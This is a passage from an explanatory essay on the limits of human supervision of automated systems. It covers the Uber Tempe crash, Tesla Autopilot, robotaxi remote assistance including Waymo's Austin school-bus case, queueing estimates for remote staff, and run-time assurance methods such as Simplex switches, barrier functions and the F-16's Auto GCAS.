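Uber had removed another safeguard, which made the operator's attention matter more. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test, the system also either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

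Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. If a collision was unavoidable after the delay, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The design relied on the operator to act, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators, and with so few checks, the real number of violations may have been much higher. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's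 recordings. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months earlier.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

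### Who takes the blame

The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

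The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they could barely control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe crash fits this idea only in part. The operator had a working brake, a clear view and enough time, which is more control than "barely" suggests and certainly more than the 737 MAX crews had when several alarms went off together. She was also streaming a show, in breach of a rule she knew. The idea fits the aftermath better. Uber designed a job that people are known to do badly, removed the second person and the backup braking, and seldom checked whether anyone was doing the job. Punishing one operator doesn't change any of those decisions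 for the next operator.

When Uber resumed testing its self-driving cars in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic braking on, and its own software no longer held back braking. Uber again put two people in each car, limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and added a camera that warned them if they looked away for several seconds. It made these changes together, while also testing at lower speeds and on a one-mile loop, so the effect of each change can't be separated from the others.

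### Tesla drivers

Tesla's Autopilot puts ordinary drivers in a similar position. It steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. In an investigation that closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was or may have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal. NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to tell when the hazard came into view, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds before the crash.

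NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because updated cars were still crashing. In October 2025, it began investigating reports that Tesla's more advanced supervised system had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes.

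The crash figures show that several seconds of clear visibility often aren't enough for a driver who has stopped watching to avoid a crash. They leave out the errors that drivers corrected, so they can't show what share of Autopilot's mistakes drivers catch, or whether the system causes more crashes than it prevents.

### Doctors and unsafe advice

People who are paying full attention can also fail by trusting a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed that it was running normally. In interviews, the same pilots said that such a warning alone would not make them shut down an engine.

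Evidence from hospitals is more encouraging. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward and gave them treatment recommendations from an AI system, some of which were deliberately unsafe. The research group had previously worked on AI Clinician, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records to recommend fluids and drugs for sepsis. Most doctors quickly rejected the unsafe advice, and many asked for a senior colleague. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones. But they did not go back to the patient's charts and monitors to check the advice, and a few accepted it after an experimenter playing a nurse encouraged them to.

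Unlike the operator in Tempe, the doctors were in the loop, had time to think and could ask for help. They also treated patients without the system every day, which preserved the skills that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose. The unsafe advice was fairly frequent and extreme enough for an expert to recognise. Doctors would find it much harder to catch a policy that was slightly wrong for one patient in a thousand.

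### Green's objection

A rule that requires human supervision may do more harm than having no rule if people supervise badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that having a person nominally in charge makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, so officials adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

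Green's objection concerns government decisions such as bail and welfare, but it also applies to machines. Uber's system delayed braking, which made sense only if the operator would act during the delay. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX likewise depended on pilots responding within seconds. In both cases, engineers accepted a more dangerous design because they counted on a person to intervene.

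The objection is strongest against supervision that nobody has tested, but it does not show that removing the person would be safer. The earlier Lion Air crew saved their aircraft from the fault that destroyed it the next day, and no automatic system would have done that. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper, argues that designers too often treat variation in human performance as a defect to eliminate, although many safety measures depend on people's ability to adapt. Accident reports also tend to leave out the many times someone noticed a problem and dealt with it.

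Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an effective supervisor needs:

- enough causal power to change what the system does or limit its effects
- access to the relevant facts about the system and its surroundings
- enough self-control to act on their own judgement, which tiredness or distraction can undermine
- intentions that fit the role, such as actually wanting to prevent harm

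The operator in Tempe had the causal power to intervene. Her access to information was mixed, since she could see the road but not that the software kept reclassifying what was ahead. Her self-control and intentions failed, and Uber did little to support or check either. Assessing these four conditions is more useful than merely requiring a human in the car, because an investigator can examine each one separately and an engineer can address most of them. However, a supervisor who meets all four may still look away at the wrong moment.

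### Which measures help?

Attention monitoring, the most common remedy in cars, can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are ready to intervene. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested it with 76 drivers on a closed track. The car drove almost perfectly for about half an hour and reminded drivers who looked away or took their hands off the wheel. It then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

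Shorter shifts help keep attention from fading. When Mackworth's observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. The breaks prevented the increase of ten percentage points or more in missed signals, but observers still missed 15%, as they did when fresh. Uber's four-hour limit is eight times as long as these watching periods, so it probably does more to prevent exhaustion than to maintain attention.

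Training can expose supervisors to failures before they face them at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with the help of software that diagnosed faults. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might be wrong. Even the students with this experience did not check everything, and the training did not clearly reduce how often students followed a wrong diagnosis.

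Another option is to give the supervisor part of the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulated combat task in which software found and identified targets. People responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept control of the final weapon release than when the software did everything. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control a plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. But the work has to require thought. She points out that operators can log numbers without noticing what they are.

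These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results cannot be combined into a single estimate of how much supervision improves. It is uncertain, for example, whether adding a second person helps. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the safety driver streaming a television show in Tempe. In aviation experiments, however, a second crew member did not reduce automation bias, perhaps because each person relied on the other as well as on the machine.

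An operator can test how well its own supervisors perform by staging failures without warning them and counting how many they catch. If they catch every failure in 29 independent drills, the operator can use the reasoning behind the rule of three to claim, with 95% confidence, that they catch more than 90% of failures like the staged ones. This is far easier than proving that a policy almost never fails, because the operator can create the failures it needs.

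Frequent drills would overstate how well supervisors perform, because people watch a machine more closely when they have recently seen it fail. That extra attention is useful, but Bainbridge warns that supervisors will not trust a system if engineers artificially increase its failure rate. Staging the drills in a simulator, or telling supervisors afterwards which failures were staged, should reduce this distrust. Supervisors should also have their normal workload and shift length.

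## How many systems can one person supervise?

A supervisor's normal workload may include many machines, because a policy saves little labour if every copy of it needs its own attendant. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can serve the fan-out. If a machine can be left alone for an average time N and then needs the person for an average time I, the fan-out is roughly

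F = (N + I) / I

A warehouse robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 10. That minute must include the time the operator takes to understand the problem as well as fix it. A test car whose operator must watch the road the whole time has N = 0, so its fan-out is 1.

### Why averages mislead

Ten robots with a fan-out of 10 would keep one person fully occupied only if each robot called for help just as the person finished with the previous one. In practice, requests bunch together. Queueing theory usually assumes that working times and help times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. Under that assumption, and with the same averages, a robot waits an average of about two minutes for help that takes one minute on average, even though the person is idle 17% of the time. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute,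 but the person is idle for more than half the shift.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the robots need help independently of one another. A power cut or a snowstorm can make hundreds of machines with the same policy call for help within minutes, and a staffing level based on an ordinary day is of little use for predicting how long they will wait.

### Advice from a distance

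Much of the public information about remote staff comes from letters that seven driverless-vehicle companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that these staff can send a truck information and advice but cannot steer or brake it. If nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

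Waymo's arrangement is similar but much larger. In its letter of 17 February 2026, the company reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. The agents don't watch the cars between requests. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software assigns to an agent with the right certificate. The agent answers and returns to the pool. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car may reject the advice, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the situation itself before an agent replies.

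These figures work out to about 43 cars per agent. If every car were on the road, each could get at most 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour. Across Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips, the same staff could give each trip at most a little under two minutes. The cars may use far less time than this.

Waymo's fleet has grown since then. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with a Waymo service on 1 September, up from six cities in February, and noted that the company does not disclose its exact fleet size. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* put Waymo's fleet at nearly 4,000 cars. If Waymo still had 70 agents, there would be about 57 cars for each, but it may well have hired more.

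Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can advise a car, nudge it forwards or backwards, change its route and, as a last resort, drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. This is meant to let them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a much narrower tool. A specially trained agent could use it to prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

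### What the companies would not tell the Senate

Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026) that all seven companies had declined to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. Waymo called this figure and its ratio of operators to vehicles trade secrets. May Mobility argued that such numbers were not comparable between companies and could mislead.

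May Mobility's argument has some merit, since companies may differ on whether a cleanliness check counts as a request. But without the request rate, nobody outside a company can calculate its fan-out or tell whether 70 agents is ample or barely enough. A common definition of a request would address the inconsistency better than keeping the rate secret.

The companies were more forthcoming about delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker.

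| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; creep a stopped car onto the shoulder | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | Advise or approve the car's plan | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Advise or approve the car's plan | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 ms |
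| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk and criticises Waymo for placing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Its criticism of the delay seems overstated for staff who only give advice. They take seconds to read and answer a question, so an extra tenth of a second hardly matters as long as the car keeps driving safely while it waits. Delay matters much more when a person is steering remotely. The same document cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, the only company whose staff drive cars remotely on public roads, gave no figure for its delay.

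### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut described earlier, on 20 December 2025, affected nearly a third of the city and led to more confirmation requests than Waymo's staff could promptly answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked during smaller outages, but by December the fleet had become too large for them.

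Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, and the number of cars affected is uncertain. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that nearly 1,600 cars stalled, while School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* mentions hundreds. Neither gives a source for its number.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo gave its own. The power cut might have taken down the phone network, the cars might have rejected every suggestion the agents made, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity. Waymo's later statement about a backlog fits the third explanation best, though it doesn't show whether better sorting would have helped much.

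### A queue with invented numbers

A simple calculation, using invented request rates, shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds to answer. That makes 1,500 minutes of work per hour, enough to occupy 25 agents. A company with 70 agents on duty would seem to have nearly three times as many as it needs.

Then the power fails in part of the city, and 800 of the cars start to ask a question every four minutes.

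| Situation | Requests per hour | Agents fully occupied |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 cars ask once an hour | 3,000 | 25 |
| 800 cars ask every four minutes, the rest once an hour | 14,200 | 118 |
| 800 cars ask every eight minutes, the rest once an hour | 8,200 | 68 |

Seventy agents can answer 8,400 questions an hour, so in the second case the backlog begins to grow by about 97 questions a minute. It doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not ask another question. If the average wait is w minutes, a car in the dark area asks every 4 + w minutes instead of every four, and a car elsewhere asks every 60 + w. The queue settles when the cars ask as many questions per minute as the agents can answer:

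800/(4 + w) + 2,200/(60 + w) = 140

The wait works out to about 3.6 minutes, with roughly 500 cars waiting at any moment. The queue is limited only because waiting cars have stopped making progress, so the limit is not very reassuring.

About 125 of those 500 cars would be outside the dark area, delayed by a problem unrelated to them. If the agents answered these cars first, their waits would almost disappear, and the average wait inside the dark area would rise by only about nine seconds. This supports Smith's point about sorting requests, but sorting can do little for the cars inside the dark area.

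The real situation could be worse than the calculation. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A blocked car may also send a request for help, and an agent who answers that request first cannot help until the car in front moves. The order in which agents answer requests therefore matters a great deal, and software that treats each car as a separate case cannot work out the right order.

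The phone network also limits supervision, because adding agents doesn't help if they can't reach the cars. A long power cut can disable mobile masts, and hundreds of cars sending video from a few blocks could slow whatever service remains, though there is no evidence that network problems caused the jams in December. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact can keep driving safely until it finds a place to pull over. If hundreds of cars lost contact in the same district, they would all be looking for a place to pull over at the same time.

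### The school bus in Austin

An agent who answers quickly may still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

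There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The software already had a poor record around school buses, though the agent's mistake is the obvious cause in this case. Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to School Bus Fleet. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo told the agency it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Violations continued after the recall, and another on 14 January involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB mentions a remote agent only in the 12 January case.

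That morning, the software could not determine on its own whether the bus's signals were active, even after an update meant to improve how it handled buses. The agent misread the scene or saw too little of it. The car then needed only that one person's answer to move. Preventing any one of these failures would probably have kept the car from moving.

Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, because this safeguard is weakest for the questions on which a car most needs help. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But the car in this case requested help with the bus because it could not resolve the question itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

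The agent's location and connection speed are weaker explanations. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. The agent worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing played no part, and a delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide stop arms that stayed out for the whole exchange. Image quality, the wording of the question and pressure to answer quickly seem more promising. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, though no published evidence shows that it did here.

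In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman puts more weight on the company's decisions. He points out that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, and that Waymo refused. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Waymo maintained that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, but he offers this as a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it shouldn't be given much weight.

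The NTSB gave no probable cause in its preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, and all the Austin cases were still under investigation. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

### Crashes with a remote driver

When remote staff drive the car themselves, their mistakes can cause a crash directly. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two such cases in Austin, both with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

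The third case happened in Houston in May 2026, after a Tesla stopped on a dead-end road. According to Tesla's account, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, an operator was guiding the car out when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) notes that this was the first crash Tesla formally recorded as remote operation.

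By November, the count of Tesla crashes under remote driving had reached five. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, found from federal crash reports that four of the five cars had stopped or could not continue on their own before the operator took control. It found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Those companies' staff don't normally drive the cars, so the comparison reflects a difference in how the companies operate and doesn't show that Tesla's operators are careless. The crash rate per remote takeover is unknown because Tesla won't disclose how often its staff take over.

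Delay and a limited view are the usual explanations. In WIRED, the researcher Noah Goodall asked how much of the scene Tesla's operators can see, how sharply, and with what delay. The speeds give some indication of which matters more. At 9 mph, a car covers four metres in a second, so with even a moderate delay added to the operator's reaction time, it could hit a barricade. At 2 mph, it covers less than a metre in a second, so delay is a poor explanation. The operator more likely could not see the stump in the grass. A person standing beside the car might have missed the stump too, but would have felt the ground slope.

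The low speeds are a sensible precaution that limits the damage. They also make remote driving unsuitable for emergencies, because an operator who can take over only when a car has almost stopped cannot prevent it from colliding.

### Rules for remote staff

No federal standard governed remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings in March 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he called for one, and School Bus Fleet reported that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation.

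Zoox trains its staff to meet California's regulations for driverless cars, and Nuro reports that the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. Zoox also operates under a federal exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

The main industry standard is a voluntary best practice published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, part of SAE's industry programme. It distinguishes advising a vehicle remotely from driving it remotely, and covers how to train remote assistants. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote programme against this standard, including a visit of several days to one of its centres. Such an audit can show that staff follow their procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that there are enough staff for the worst day of the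 year.

Without common rules, practice varies widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Most of the companies stress that their staff do not drive. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman calls the safety case for remote assistance "fundamentally broken" and argues that it lets companies avoid responsibility. The Austin case partly supports him, because a person who never touched the controls still helped to cause a dangerous violation, but it does not show that the cars would be safer without remote assistance.

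### Asking less, and waiting safely

The most direct way to shorten a queue is to reduce the number of requests. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests to agents. In the invented example, halving the rate of requests in the dark area shortens the queue as much as hiring 50 more agents. However, when a car stops sending a request, no one reviews that decision. To be confident that the requests were unnecessary, Waymo would need to know how often its agents had corrected the cars at dark signals.

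A company can also match the number of cars to the number of staff. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. This works best if the company acts before requests queue up, since a car already stuck at a junction is hard to withdraw.

Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, which makes a slow reply much less dangerous. This works better on a freeway with a wide shoulder than on a city street, where a safe place to stop may be several blocks away.

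None of these measures would have helped in Austin, where the reply was prompt but wrong. A wrong "No" to a question like that one could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" delays an empty car for a minute or so. The car could stay put until the bus retracts its stop arms, or ask a second agent before accepting a "No". Two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake, but the extra check would take only a few seconds of staff time.

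Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that assume lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads, and that involve local officials. A company that knows its own request rates could include in such a plan a limit on how many cars can be in the dark area at once. With the invented rates above, 70 agents can keep up with the whole fleet as long as no more than about 385 cars are in the dark area, so the company should stop sending cars there once it reaches that number.

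## Can a machine take over the supervisor's job?

A human supervisor may look away, react too late or have too many machines to watch. Software can check every action, even during a dull shift, and respond in a fraction of a second. The Nashville signs and the X-62A test jet already rely on such checks. But people have to define when the software should step in, either by writing rules in advance or by training it on examples.

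### A switch and a backup

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller that they cannot prove safe. In a common version, the Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller such as a learned policy runs the machine most of the time. Before the policy can cause harm, a switch that monitors the machine's state transfers control to a much simpler backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. The backup might brake a car to a stop or fly an aircraft in circles through clear airspace.

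The safety argument then depends on the switch and the backup, however complicated the policy is. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers do not have to verify the safeguard again when the policy changes. This makes frequent updates much easier. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the policy itself is safe, and see run-time assurance as a supplement to it.

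Timing the switch to the backup is difficult. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. The switch has to act earlier, while the machine is still in a recoverable state, one from which the backup can keep it within every limit.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that one popular rule can switch away from the policy too late. Under that rule, the software simulates the policy a short time ahead and switches only if the simulation ends in a violation. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry needs 40 metres to brake. If the software simulates one second ahead, it first predicts a collision when the lorry is 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop.

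Switching at the edge of the recoverable states solves this problem but can be too cautious, because the policy may have been about to steer safely around the lorry. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for better switching rules. In most of their simulated scenarios, which included aircraft following one another and avoiding obstacles, these rules let the untrusted controller run more of the time. Their safety proof covers a simplified model with a finite number of states, so the safety of a switch designed this way still depends on how well the model matches the real aircraft.

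### Shields and barrier functions

Before the policy chooses each action, a shield removes every option that would lead to a state from which no strategy could guarantee safety. The masking step in Nashville is similar but simpler, because it checks only the limit at the next sign. A full shield has to consider everything that could follow, including the worst moves that other vehicles might make. Miller and colleagues note that this requires a model of the system and can take a lot of computation. The shield also has to stay in place for as long as the policy runs.

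Control barrier functions do a similar job for actions that vary continuously, such as braking or steering. Engineers define a safety margin h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The software then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink no faster than α times its own size. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre per second. A margin that starts above zero can never fall below h(0)e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero.

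For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable margin is

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the hardest braking available. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If the car brakes at a rate b, the margin shrinks at v(1 − b/a), and the condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

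The table applies this to a car travelling at 20 metres per second at each distance, with a = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Fastest the margin may shrink | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 30 m/s | Acceleration of no more than 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | No acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
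| 40 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

This kind of filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the policy's output. A Simplex switch with the same backup could wait until 40 metres to intervene and then brake as hard as possible. With a smaller α, the filter intervenes earlier but more gently. At α = 0.25 per second, it would forbid acceleration from 120 metres.

The software that supervised a pilot on the X-62A achieved a similar result by blending the pilot's command with a backup command. At every moment, it simulated the backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, and calculated the smallest margin h during the turn. Singletary and colleagues gave the backup command a share of e^(−βh) and the pilot's command the rest. If β is 1, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 3, half at 0.7 and all at zero. Blending avoids some of the heavy calculation that barrier functions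 can require for a complicated aircraft. In earlier tests, the same approach stopped a small drone from more than 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a virtual fence.

### When the safety layer has the wrong model

All these methods require knowledge of what the machine can do. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² stops in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 metres. A person who takes 2.5 seconds to react, slightly less than the average takeover time, travels another 50 metres before braking.

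| Who brakes | Dry road, 5 m/s² | Slippery road, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Software with negligible delay | 40 m | 67 m |
| Person who needs 2.5 seconds | 90 m | 117 m |

If an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead on a dry road, the software can stop in time but a person can't. Training and attention are unlikely to remove the whole difference, so hazards this close have to be left to a machine.

On the slippery road, however, a safety layer that assumes dry-road braking starts to brake 27 metres too late. The car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second, or 28 miles per hour, even though the software works as designed. The barrier filter in the earlier table would do better because it starts to slow the car at 80 metres, but the car would still hit the obstacle at about 5 metres per second. If the engineers took the braking figure from the simulator used to train the policy, the policy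 and its safeguard would share an error and could fail together.

Engineers could assume a deceleration of 3 m/s² on every road. The layer would be safe in both conditions, but on dry roads it would intervene up to 27 metres earlier than necessary, and drivers or operators might switch it off. The software could instead estimate grip as it drives, although gentle driving provides little data for that estimate.

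Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. The tests on the X-62A provide a mild example. Singletary and colleagues modelled the force on the aircraft as following each command smoothly, without overshooting. In that model, keeping the command between 0.2 and 4 g guaranteed that the force stayed in that range too. In flight, the force overshot slightly. This did no harm, but it shows that the aircraft can cross the limit even when the mathematical proof is correct.

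### The F-16 that recovered itself

The best evidence for giving a machine authority over a person comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Singletary and colleagues describe flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths. Hard turns make this more likely because the force drains blood from the pilot's head, and the pilot can lose consciousness. US F-16s received the system in autumn 2014.

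Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning. It would work in much the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

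Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The aircraft also gave him pull-up warnings. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of the fall, the aircraft would have dropped 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

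The instructor was an expert, paid full attention and understood the danger almost at once, but he could only talk to the pilot, who couldn't hear him. An alarm would have failed for the same reason, so the system saved the pilot and the aircraft only because it could act without the pilot's consent.

One case can't show how often the system succeeds, but this one is unusually clear evidence because the pilot was unconscious. A pilot who is awake might pull up at the last second without the system's help, so a simple count of activations would overstate the number of lives saved.

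Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a collision avoidance system that kept interrupting them would be dangerous in itself. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) sets two conditions for an activation that is not a nuisance. The system must use the strongest manoeuvre the aircraft allows, and the lowest point of the recovery must just touch the edge of the avoidance zone around the ground. Together, these conditions make the system wait until the last moment to act. A gentler recovery would have to start sooner, when a pilot might still be in full control of a deliberate low pass.

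A system that waits until there is no spare height depends heavily on its terrain map, its sensors and its model of the aircraft, just as the car that waits until 40 metres depends on its estimate of grip. The designers can add height to the avoidance zone to cover errors in the map, sensors and model, but then the system will interrupt more low passes.

MCAS on the 737 MAX also had authority over pilots, with disastrous results. It pushed the aircraft towards the ground, so a needless activation could be fatal. A needless activation of Auto GCAS at height would only be annoying, because the system briefly steers the aircraft away from the ground and then gives control back. Before letting a machine overrule a person, engineers should therefore ask what happens if it does so by mistake.

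### A safeguard that also teaches

A car or robot that meets ice needs a backup whose model changes with the conditions. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, propose such a design for a policy that continues to learn on the real machine. It has three parts:

- The "student" is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning and normally controls the machine.
- The "teacher" is a controller based on the physics of the machine. Its only task is safety.
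- The trigger gives control to the teacher when the machine reaches a boundary set some way inside the real safety limits, which leaves time for delays in computing and in the motors.

When the teacher takes over, it updates its physical model from the latest sensor readings and calculates a control rule that should bring the machine back inside the boundary. The student then regains control. The student also trains on recordings of the teacher's recoveries, using more of them the closer the machine is to its limits.

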